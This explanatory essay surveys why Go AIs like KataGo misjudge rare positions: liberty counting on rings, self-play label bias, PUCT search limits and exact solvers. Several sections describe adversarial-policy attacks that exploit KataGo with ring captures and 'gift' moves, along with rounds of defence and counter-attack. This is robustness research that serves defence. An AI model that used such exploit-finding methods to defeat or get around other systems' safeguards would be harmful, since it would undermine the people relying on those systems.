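If every heap holds one counter, Nim reduces to *parity*, and the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd. Adding or removing one heap changes the winner. Theorists measure this sensitivity with *average sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all possible inputs.

A capturing race is closer to *majority*, the function that outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, than to parity. With 101 inputs, parity has an average sensitivity of 101, while majority's is about 8 because flipping one input changes the majority only when the other 100 are evenly split.

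*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can compute majority but not parity. For *n* inputs, the average sensitivity of any function that one layer computes grows only slightly faster than the square root of *n*, while that of parity grows as *n*. Two layers are enough to compute parity in principle. Earlier constructions relied on assumptions that don't hold for transformers in practical use, and the paper's four-layer construction removes several of them.

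Modern networks have many more than four layers, so the main obstacle is training. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, note that transformers can represent parity but are very hard to train to compute it. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) summarises their explanation: transformers that compute sensitive functions occupy only a small volume of the space of possible weights. Training has to find unusually precise weights with little guidance. When the inputs are random, a network that computes the parity of 100 of 101 inputs perfectly and ignores the last is right only half the time, the same as one that ignores them all.

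Self-play makes this worse because misplayed games give winning positions the wrong label. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that, with a modest share of wrong labels, a network can do no better than guessing when it computes the parity of moderately long inputs.

Little of this applies to ordinary capturing races. A network with only a rough count of liberties gets most races right, and it gets more right as the count improves. It should be unreliable when the two sides' liberty counts are close and good elsewhere. Yet KataGo has misjudged some races by a wide margin, with almost complete confidence.

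### How an adversary beat KataGo

Those races involve *cyclic groups*, large groups of stones that form a ring. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After they blocked that trick with a hand-written rule, training produced an adversary that wins by capturing rings.

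KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary's other stones then surround the ring and capture all of it. The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly. On the team's page *Human games*, Tony Wang, a Go novice, convincingly beats it. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's trick by studying its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. In *Scientific American*, David Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

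For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. This evaluation error leads to execution errors much earlier, when KataGo does not rescue a group that its network scores as safe.

### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Information in a convolutional network moves only from neighbour to neighbour, so the network could count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone and adding each stone's own liberties along the way. In a group shaped like a line or a tree, the totals reach the ends and stop, so each liberty counts once.

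Because a ring has no end, a total can travel all the way round, return to the stone where it began and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has six liberties and the opposing group has eight. The ring is losing the race, but if the totals go round twice, the network counts twelve and scores the ring as well ahead. Wu compares this to the common programming mistake of exploring a graph without recording which nodes have already been visited. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are very common.

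Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple count is nearly always right and training creates little pressure to replace it. The misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudged his test positions in the same way.

These tests are strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They don't show that the network counts liberties twice, since nobody has found the running total inside it. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that convolution and scarce data together produce the error, even if the details are wrong.

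Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differ by one stone, which completes the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A version of KataGo that had trained on cyclic positions differed from the original in much the same way at those channels, which ties them to the weakness. The lateness of this difference is consistent with a count that has to travel round a large ring, though it would also be consistent with other slow computations. Du found that Leela Zero, by contrast, had mostly determined a ladder's outcome by its fifth block.

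If Wu is right, KataGo's network learned a rule that works in almost every game, which is why it is so confident when the rule fails. The Nim networks failed differently, because they learned no useful rule on larger boards.

### Retraining and new attacks

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from hand-made positions with rings on the board. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months Wu saw a dramatic change in how the network judged many such positions, and by May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits.

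The defence worked against that adversary but not against new ones. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
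|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | Ring attack after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
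| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer-based program | Ring attack after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows use different amounts of search, so they don't show which defence is best. For example, the separately trained attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Still, every defence lost to some new attack, which usually took a fraction of the compute used to train the defender.

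The "gift" attack is a separate weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing when it needs to. This revives a dead group of the adversary's, with disastrous results. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves forbidden by the repetition rule.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Given enough visits, KataGo soon beat each attacker more than 95% of the time. It still resisted earlier attackers, so forgetting doesn't explain why it lost to new ones. The new attackers varied the size and position of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and the variants about equally easy to answer. KataGo had learned to handle particular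 kinds of ring without learning what they have in common.

Tseng and colleagues' transformer-based program tested Wu's idea more directly, because a transformer can compute totals without passing them from each point on the board to its neighbours. The program reached about the level of top human players, but it also lost to ring attacks and misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution isn't the cause. They suspect self-play training, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots.

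This counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, though he had said he didn't know whether transformers would do better. The rest of his explanation could still be right, because a transformer also has to work out which stones belong to the same group. If rings are rare in its games, it too may learn a method of counting that fails on them.

Ju and colleagues also tested their network, which mixes convolution and transformer blocks, against the ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. The architecture of KataGo's new transformer networks is therefore unlikely to protect them from ring attacks on its own, and their training games are a more likely source of protection.

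## Lines that training seldom visits

A program that learns by self-play trains only on positions that its own games reach, and those games seldom contain large rings. Training can also make a forced sequence rare if the program misplays it, learns to score it badly and stops entering it.

### What a value network learns from its own games

In AlphaZero-style training, every position in a finished game gets a label of 1 if the player to move went on to win and 0 if that player lost. Training reduces the average squared difference between the network's output and these labels, as it did for AlphaGo's value network. The program's own mistakes during the game therefore affect the labels.

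Suppose Black has a won position in which only one move wins, and the program misses that move 30% of the time. If Black wins whenever the program finds the move and loses whenever it doesn't, then over many games 70% of the labels are 1 and 30% are 0. A network that outputs *v* has an average squared error of 0.7(1 − *v*)² + 0.3*v*², which is smallest at *v* = 0.7. The error there is 0.21, compared with 0.30 at the correct value of 1, so training pushes the network away from the correct value. More games of the same quality only bring the output closer to 0.7.

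*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes two differences in KataGo's training. KataGo measures error with cross-entropy instead, but in this example that is also smallest at 0.7. Its network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, so after a loss the data shows which stones the network had wrongly rated as safe. This speeds up learning, but the ownership labels come from the same games, including the 30% in which Black misses the move.

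The average label falls as the forced sequence gets longer. If the program misses each only move 30% of the time, the label averages 0.7 when the win takes one only move and 0.49 when it takes two in a row. Suppose Black also has a quiet alternative that wins 60% of the time. The program will still play the forced line if it needs one only move, and can then learn to miss that move less often. If the line needs two, the program will play the quiet move instead, even though the forced line wins with correct play.

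The policy network then makes the avoidance last, because it learns to predict how the search divides its visits among the possible moves. A move with a low value gets few visits, so the policy network gives it a lower probability, and the next search visits it even less. Eventually the line disappears from the games and the value network gets no labels for it, so its output there depends on what it has learned from other positions.

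Self-play programs add random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so the search still considers some unusual moves. But if the noise leads the program into a forced sequence and the program misses the second move, the game adds another label of 0. The opponent uses the same network, so it can't expose the gap either.

Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, has an exact solver, so researchers can count the wrong labels. For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) recorded 60 games that AlphaZero-style programs played against themselves after training. In 814 positions the player to move would have lost against correct play, but in 117 of them (14%) that player went on to win. All 117 would have the wrong label if used as training data. The rate during training could differ, since the programs were still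 changing and their search included more noise.

### A week of training on one problem

The *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The position fills most of the board, and the task is to find the best score Black can get by moving first. The main line contains a rare formation called a hanezeki and races between huge groups with no margin for error. Some early choices have effects 100 moves later.

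David Wu wrote in *Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World* (2019), a post on Jane Street's blog, that every earlier program, including KataGo, almost completely failed to understand the problem. The programs missed many of the key moves because the shapes are so unusual, and the fights require more precision than general knowledge of Go provides.

Wu therefore trained KataGo on this problem for a week, using 28 GPUs and starting from its strongest network. About 70% of the self-play games began from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. About one in six of the problem games began from the problem's initial position, and the others began from positions in variations that human analysts had studied or that KataGo preferred. KataGo received only the positions, without the analysts' moves or verdicts.

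In each game, Wu also set *komi*, the points White receives for moving second, close to the value that KataGo rated as fair at the time. A mistake worth a point or two could change the winner, so the labels carried information about precise play.

The problem's analysts published the findings in a forum thread, *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (Cassandra, 2019), where Wu described the week. For much of midweek, KataGo's main line led to a capturing race that it wrongly scored as a huge win for Black. During that time, White began to avoid the hanezeki altogether by choosing other moves within the first ten, and often lost by 5 to 10 points.

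As in the example, a wrong value kept the program out of the line that would have corrected it. Here the program did recover and found the moves that refute Black's supposed win. The starting positions probably helped, since most of the problem games began inside the variations, where White could no longer avoid them.

KataGo was also slow to find the *guzumi*, a black move that Go players would normally reject as bad shape. *The History of the Problem's Final Score* (2015), part of a website about Igo Hatsuyôron 120, says a human amateur discovered the move in 2007. Wu noticed KataGo suggesting it strongly only in about the last two days of training.

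Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *New Story Line 2022* (2022) gives two possible reasons for the delay. Black's supposed win in the capturing race depends on Black not having played the guzumi, so KataGo had little reason to try the guzumi while it overrated that race. Also, once White plays KataGo's improvements elsewhere, the guzumi gains Black only one point overall.

In the best human line before the experiment, Black won by three points. KataGo's new moves changed the result to a win for White by two points, or at least by one. The margin is uncertain partly because KataGo did not yet support the Japanese rules, for which the problem was written.

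The trained network still misjudged a few lines, giving estimates far from the results of playing them out. In some lines it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seem to be the right moves. Later specialised networks had similar trouble in positions they had seldom trained on. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) describes a test in which two moves came in an unusual order. About half of a series of self-play games contained mistakes, and more search did not reliably reduce them. Adding these games to the training material helped a great deal, but some errors remained.

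The new verdict held in games between two specialised networks from October 2023 to March 2024, with White again winning by two points, though Igo Hatsuyôron 120 warns that the lines may still contain errors. Agreement among KataGo networks is also weaker evidence than a proof, since they may misjudge the same positions.

The week of training changed the network's data and weights but not its design. A network of this size can therefore represent most of what the problem requires, at least with the help of search, and it failed earlier mainly because of its training. The experiment does not show that general training would find the answer, because Wu knew which board to train on and ordinary self-play would almost never produce it. He also had years of human analysis to supply starting positions, and he left open whether training from the initial position alone would have worked. It was a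 single, informal run, so we can't tell which parts of the method were necessary.

### Rare lines in ordinary Go

Similar gaps occur in standard openings, not just in composed problems, which are unusual by design. The Flying Dagger is a family of corner opening sequences associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. In *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), Wu, writing as lightvector, suggests that it may be more complex than the two openings traditionally known for their difficulty. He found that some of its lines are very difficult, or outright blind spots, for programs that train without aid.

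KataGo's developers added outside positions to its training by hand. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the training data for these networks came from games that used human and other outside positions. Some were only starting positions, while others came with a "hint", a potentially good but unexpected move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played all the games itself, so the labels still came from self-play. The developers later used hand-made positions to help KataGo handle cyclic groups.

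The developers hoped that the new networks would understand the Flying Dagger significantly better, but warned that they might still understand it imperfectly. They also warned that the networks might be slightly weaker against earlier versions, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom arise in those games. This makes progress hard to measure, because a match can't test whether a program has learned a line that neither side enters.

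Life-and-death problems, in which one side must save a group of stones, allow a more exact check because a solver can prove the answer. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven problems that its solvers had solved using a small network of five residual blocks. The network's values run from −1 (a certain loss for the player in question) to 1 (a certain win).

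In one problem, Black moves first and can live. After one of the moves in the solution, the network gave White a value of 0.99, and in a position that follows, it gave Black −0.61. Both values wrongly favour White. In another problem, White has to sacrifice three stones to live. After White's correct first move, the network gave Black a value of 0.99, and only search brought this down to −0.95.

The first problem contains a pattern called *ishinoshita*, or "under the stones", and the second contains a similar one. A player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the space they leave and captures some of the opponent's stones. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns may be too rare in the training data and propose adding more, but they did not test whether this helps.

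Another possible cause is that the network is too small to connect a sacrifice with the capture that follows several moves later. In a third problem, which can also involve a sacrifice, the network's values were inaccurate for the first two moves and correct after the third. The seven examples can't distinguish between the two causes. They also don't give an error rate, because a strong amateur chose them for their interesting features.

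### Larger networks and more varied games

If rare positions cause the errors, a larger network might have room to learn both the rare positions and the common ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) tested this on four small board games. It found that a position's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, with an exponent between 0.8 and 1. The thousandth most common position therefore occurs 250 to 1,000 times less often than the most common one.

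In Connect Four, the value networks' errors, measured against an exact solver, tended to grow as positions became rarer, even though a conventional search program solved the rarer positions faster. This is good evidence that rarity affects error separately from difficulty. Larger networks made smaller errors.

In Oware and Checkers, however, networks beyond a certain size played worse. The larger Oware networks predicted late positions better and early ones worse. The largest network improved on early positions at first, then stopped improving and got worse. Neumann and Gros suspect the changing labels, because the result of an early position depends on how the program currently plays, while the result of a late position is nearly fixed. These networks had only three hidden layers, so we can infer little about Go programs from the sizes at which they failed, but a network of any size still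 learns from the labels that self-play provides.

KataGo's main run had moved to its new transformer networks by September 2026, and the training is fast and healthy, according to the project. That is encouraging for overall strength but doesn't show whether the new networks handle rare lines better.

Varying the starting positions changes the data itself, but the choice of positions matters. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training a strong 15-block network for 9-by-9 Go in three ways. The first always started from the empty board. The second also started from earlier positions chosen at random. The third favoured positions with high *regret*, which is the average squared difference between the program's evaluations from that position onward and the game's final result.

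| Training | Win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 69.3% |
| Empty board only | 70.2% |
| Random earlier positions | 69.2% |
| High-regret positions | 78.2% |

Random restarts had helped early in training, when the program could learn something from almost any position. By this stage it had mastered most positions, so few random restarts were useful.

In one high-regret position from a separate training run, the only winning plan was to make a seki with a move at H9. White's win rate against an earlier program rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training. In another position with the same structure, where H9 was the only winning move, the win rate rose from 47% to 85%, so the network had learned something that applied beyond a single position.

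Regret compares the program's evaluation of a position with the result of the program's own play, so it can be low when both are wrong. If the program scores a won position as lost, then misses the only winning move and loses, the evaluation appears correct and the position gets low regret. The method can therefore find the seki when the program sometimes plays it successfully, but it may overlook a line that the program almost never completes.

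An exact solver avoids this difficulty by supplying the correct moves. Kong and colleagues added such moves to the policy network's training in Chomp, a game in which players remove squares from a grid and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. On a 10-by-11 grid, the resulting program played all 60 test games perfectly from the usual start, but it chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. The researchers suggest that perfect play in full games may leave the program brittle in positions that such play never reaches.

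Concentrating training on one board size also leaves gaps. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* should be much better on average than the main networks on that board, but its developers expect it to misjudge a small share of variations that the main networks handle better. It also appears to have lost knowledge of some important openings on the 19-by-19 board.

Longer analysis keeps turning up mistakes, even on the small board. KataGo's opening books store the results of extensive search on 9-by-9 openings, and the February 2026 update made them about 70% larger. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the great majority of lines considered draws stayed the same, but that the added analysis resolved various blind spots and some lines changed from a draw to a win or loss, or the other way round.

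## When search follows a mistaken evaluator

Blind spots in a network can do harm because search doesn't always correct them before the program moves. The search relies on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to score what it finds. A few dozen visits can overturn some wrong judgements, but others persist after a billion.

### How a program divides its visits

In AlphaZero-style tree search, each visit adds one new position to the tree and averages the network's score for that position into the value of every move leading to it. A move's *prior* is the probability the network gives it before any search.

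On the way to the new position, the program always picks the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Programmers call this formula PUCT. *Q*(*a*) is the average score of all positions examined after the move, from the viewpoint of the player making it. *P*(*a*) is the move's prior, *N* is the number of visits to the position so far, and *n*(*a*) is the number of those visits that went to this move. The exploration constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly tried. Tian and colleagues used 1.5 for ELF OpenGo.

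The first term favours moves that have scored well, and the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits. The second term grows as the position collects visits and shrinks each time the search tries the move.

A move without visits has no average value, so the program has to assign it an estimate. Wang and colleagues explain that KataGo and Leela Zero take the average value of the position itself and subtract a penalty, which is a constant times the square root of the total prior probability of the moves already tried. Once those moves hold nearly all the prior probability, an untried move starts below the position's average by almost the full constant.

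### Two ways to miss a refutation

Suppose scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and Black makes a move to which White has 20 replies. Nineteen lose for White and one refutes Black's move. White will choose the refutation, so the true value for Black is −1. If the search visits each reply once and the network scores all 20 correctly, the average for Black is (19 − 1)/20, or +0.9.

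The network made no mistake here, and the error is temporary because PUCT sends most of White's later visits to the refutation. But the 19 favourable scores stay in the average, so it takes another 18 visits to the refutation to bring the average down to zero, or 360 to bring it to −0.9.

Delay becomes a much bigger problem when the policy network dismisses the refutation. Suppose its prior is 0.1%, another reply holds nearly all the rest, and the refutation starts 0.2 below that reply. With *c* at 1.5, the second term for the untried refutation is 1.5 × 0.001 × √*N*, or 0.0015√*N*. The favoured reply has received almost all the visits, so its own second term is about 1.5/√*N*. The search first tries the refutation when

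0.0015√*N* = 0.2 + 1.5/√*N*

This gives √*N* ≈ 140 and *N* ≈ 19,700. The position therefore needs about 20,000 visits before White's winning reply gets one.

If the value network correctly scores the position after the refutation as winning for White, the refutation's average value jumps and the search visits it more often. By then Black's move has about 20,000 visits, and a program that plays its most-visited move will not switch until another move has more. If the network again scores the position 0.2 too low to compete, the refutation gets its second visit after about 75,000 visits and its tenth after about 1.8 million.

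Leela Zero behaved similarly with network 266, giving the escape from a broken ladder only three of 1.3 million visits. With the same constant and the same gap of 0.2, a prior of about 0.04% would produce that count.

### Several misleading positions in one line

Now suppose White's refutation works only because of a second surprising move later in the same line, which also has a prior of 0.1% and a score 0.2 too low. The search won't try the second move until its position has about 20,000 visits, and all of these have to pass through the first move. As long as the first move looks 0.2 worse than the alternative, its visits grow only with the square root of *N*. The original position needs about (19,700 × 133)², or 7 trillion, visits for the first move to get 19,700.

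In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) analyze a problem in which a single player can stop or continue at each of *D* steps. Stopping at the first step earns a reward of 1 − 1/*D*, and the reward for stopping falls by 1/*D* at each later step, but continuing to the end earns 1. Continuing therefore looks like a mistake at every step except the last. They prove that under AlphaZero's rule with equal priors, the number of visits needed to find the reward of 1 roughly squares with each added step.

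For *D* = 20 and an exploration constant of 4, the paper's formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ visits, or about 10⁷⁷. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸, apparently because the example uses natural logarithms while the formula uses base 2.) Examining every line of 20 two-way choices would take only about a million visits.

This is a worst case, and Orseau and Munos note that a program could avoid the bound by never visiting a finished line twice. Few real positions mislead the search at every step. An ordinary ladder doesn't, because the policy network usually gives the next chasing move a high prior, so following the ladder takes about one visit per move. For this kind of search, the length of a forced sequence matters less than how many of its necessary moves the network rates poorly, so a three-move refutation can take more visits than a ladder across the whole board.

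### Cyclic groups under heavy search

Extra visits only partly correct KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones. Wang and colleagues found that the original ring attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

The adversary's win rate could have fallen even if KataGo was judging rings no better. The adversary chose its moves as if KataGo played without search, an assumption that becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also just form fewer rings when it searches more.

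To get around this, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win and had fairly clear right and wrong moves. The team then ran KataGo on these positions with more visits. Some of its choices were inconclusive, usually threats that delayed the decision by a move or two.

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
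|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search helped, but not steadily. In one position, KataGo found a winning move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000, and returned to a winning one at 250,000.

These games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The finished version had trained against up to 131,072. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that the finished version won against KataGo at a million visits, again choosing positions where KataGo had its last chance to win. They gave KataGo a billion visits on each position, and it chose a losing move in all five.

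The finished adversary seems to have learned to set traps that take deeper search to detect. Wang and colleagues counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the ring to the ring's capture in 25 of this adversary's wins against KataGo at 10 million visits and 25 of the earlier adversary's wins at 1,600 visits. The means were 8.36 and 6.36 moves, respectively. A *t*-test gave *p* = 0.0143, so if the true means were equal, a difference at least this large would occur in about one in 70 comparisons. The two groups differ in both the adversary and the amount of search, so the test can't separate their effects.

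A distance of eight moves is far shorter than a ladder's 57, but KataGo needed many visits to solve even shorter traps. Six of the 25 games at 1,600 visits had a distance of only three moves. KataGo solved five of those positions with 500,000 visits. It failed to solve the sixth with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. This roughly matches the arithmetic for a line with a very low prior, although a value network that keeps misjudging the ring after the right move would cause the same delay.

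### Trap states and the horizon

The older alternative to averaging is *minimax* search, which assumes that each side plays its best move. It gives a position the value of the best reply, however many bad replies there are. In the example with 20 replies, a minimax search that looks one reply ahead returns −1 at once.

A *trap state* is a position, reached by a wrong move, from which the opponent has a fairly short forced win. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, found that shallow traps are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games. They tested UCT, the forerunner of PUCT. UCT averages in the same way as PUCT but has no policy network. It missed traps that minimax finds, and spent much of its time searching lines far deeper than necessary.

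The same researchers measured this effect in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) by giving UCT the position-scoring function of GNU Chess. Even with 50,000 visits, UCT was only about as strong as a minimax search that used the same function and looked two moves ahead, counting each side's move separately. When neither program had any chess knowledge, UCT scored 94% against a minimax search that looked four moves ahead and judged positions by random play. So sampling isn't generally inferior to minimax, but it lost its advantage when both programs had a decent evaluator and one overlooked reply could decide the game.

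Ramanujan and his co-authors also looked for *soft traps*, in which the opponent gains a significant advantage but not necessarily a win. They found at least one in 52% of 50 grandmaster games, using an eight-move search to find traps that a two-move search missed. In one position Black is in check, and the two-move search selects a king move into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps a rook, so Black loses at least the rook. The right move is a pawn advance that prevents this.

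Artificial game trees helped explain why UCT performs so poorly when there are traps. In one set of trees, the first player had a winning move at the start, but the other move looked better until the search found the opponent's reply deeper in the tree.

| Depth of the opponent's winning reply | First samples favour the right move | First samples favour the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 36 visits | 148 visits |
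| Middle | 77 visits | 610 visits |
| Deep | 560 visits | 3,800 visits |

The table covers trees in which the first player's own win is also shallow. Ramanujan and colleagues found that the search effort grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves, because the opponent keeps switching between lines and the winner has to find an answer in each. With a single player, only the number of critical moves mattered. In a forced sequence the opponent has no other line to switch to, which is another reason a plain ladder takes less computation to read than a position full of side variations.

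Game programs now have policy networks that give many forcing replies a high prior, so the results for UCT overstate the danger to these programs. The danger remains when the prior is wrong, as when Leela Chess Zero missed a checkmate in five after a million visits. It also depends on the game. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* reports that UCT and minimax both do quite well with little adaptation at Mancala, a game of moving counters between pits.

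Minimax has its own characteristic failure, the *horizon effect*. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead can't detect a loss beyond that point, and it may play delaying moves that push the loss past it. Suppose a program playing White searches ten moves ahead and is caught in a working ladder that runs longer than that. The search finds the loss if White gives up the two stones, but if White runs, the stones are still on the board after ten moves and seem safe. So White runs, faces the same choice on the next turn, and adds a stone to the eventual loss each time.

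Tree search guided by networks has no fixed depth. It may follow a favoured line for 40 moves but stop after one move in a line with a low prior.

### KataGo in endgames with a known answer

Endgame puzzles test search on positions that nobody designed to fool KataGo, unlike rings, which are an extreme case that an adversary searched for. *Analysing KataGo* used 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The board splits into small separate fights, so an exact solver can work out each one and combine the results to find the winning moves, even when the solution runs to more than 60 moves.

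KataGo's strong 18-block network chose a winning move in 58.2% of the original problems without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. A weak 6-block network went from 40.0% to 43.6%. The researchers then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits. The weak network kept improving but reached only about 60%. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall.

More search sometimes worsened the choice. In a modified version of problem C.11, which has four winning moves, KataGo settled on one of them after about 1,600 visits. With a longer search, that move's average evaluation fell and KataGo switched to a losing move. KataGo had given the losing moves high winning chances throughout, so its correct choice in the shorter search was partly luck.

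Problem C.3 has only one winning move. KataGo suggested three different losing moves in different searches, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to one of them. It gave every move, including the correct one, less than a 40% chance of winning. By then the search had moved away from the move the network first ranked highest, but only to replace one mistake with another.

The researchers also had the exact solver play a winning line from nine of the problems, and used the 126 positions along the way as new starting points. Most of these are much easier than the original problems, since many offer four to ten winning moves and the fights get smaller as the game goes on. KataGo with 500 visits, though far stronger than any human, kept the win in only 90.8% of its games against the solver.

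These errors are more like those made in close capturing races than like missed refutations. Several moves have nearly the same value, and a difference of half a point decides the game. KataGo often preferred a simple capture to a slightly more valuable move along a corridor of empty points. Extra visits can't show which move is better if the network gives similar scores to the positions at the end of each line.

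### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy for a short horizon is to search further where moves are forced. Chess programs commonly search deeper after a check and follow captures until the position is quiet. A *singular extension* targets only moves more directly. The program uses a shallower search to check whether one move scores far above all the others and, if so, searches that move more deeply. The extra depth takes time away from other lines, and it is added only if the program detects that the line is forced. A rule about checks misses a quiet only move, while the singular test misses any only move that the evaluator underrates.

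Replacing averages with minimax values fixes the example with 20 replies, because one visit to the refutation is enough to change the result. It doesn't help if the search hasn't visited the refutation. It also makes the search sensitive to noise, and Ramanujan and colleagues warn that simple minimax backups "tend to be very brittle". Suppose 20 moves are equally good and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.19 too high on average, and minimax passes that score up the tree. Averaging cancels most of the noise. A program can combine the two methods by averaging the network's estimates and replacing an average with an exact result once the search has proved a win or a loss.

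*Proof-number search* tries to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether Black can capture a group, without estimating how good a position is. It counts how many unresolved positions it would have to settle in Black's favour to prove that the capture works. When Black is to move, one good move is enough, so the position takes the smallest count among its moves. When White is to move, every reply has to fail, so the search adds the counts together. It next examines a position that belongs to the proof with the fewest positions left to settle. It also keeps a matching count for disproving the claim.

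The count starts at 1 after a forcing move that leaves White one reply, and at 20 after a quiet move that leaves 20. The method therefore searches forced lines first, even if a policy network rates them as unlikely, and so it can follow a ladder that PUCT might neglect. It uses a lot of memory and can be slow when the win starts with a quiet move. It also settles only the goal it was given, so a proof that a group dies doesn't show that capturing it wins the game.

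Solvers can also use a network for guidance without relying on it for the result. The life-and-death solvers that Shih and colleagues studied identify a *relevance zone*, the part of the board that matters to a proof. If White can live using only stones and points inside the zone, no black move outside it can change the result, so the solver can skip those moves. One version solved 68 of 106 problems within five minutes each, or about 200,000 positions. A second version, which reused proved patterns whenever the zone matched, solved 83. An earlier method, which needed people to mark the search area, had solved 11.

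In one of these problems, the network gave one move a prior of 0.24 and another a prior of 0.13. The solver without pattern reuse spent about 300,000 simulations on the first move, which works but leads to a longer solution, before proving the win with the second. It needed 373,086 positions in total, while the version with pattern reuse needed 12,566. The mistaken evaluator slowed the first solver but couldn't make its proof wrong. A player guided by PUCT would have had to move when its time ran out, even if its preferred line didn't work.

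The remaining 23 problems show the limit of this approach, even for local fights that a book presents with solutions. The solvers also stop once they find any way to live. In one problem, the faster solver sacrificed two stones and lived with less territory, which the book counts as a failure. Exact solvers for Go exist only for small boards and problems with special structure, so a program still needs estimates for the rest of the game.

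### Language models that search in writing

A language model that reasons in text has to propose moves, follow replies, judge the results and decide when to go back, all in one stream of words and without a separate search program. The benchmark *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well models do this on Go life-and-death problems.

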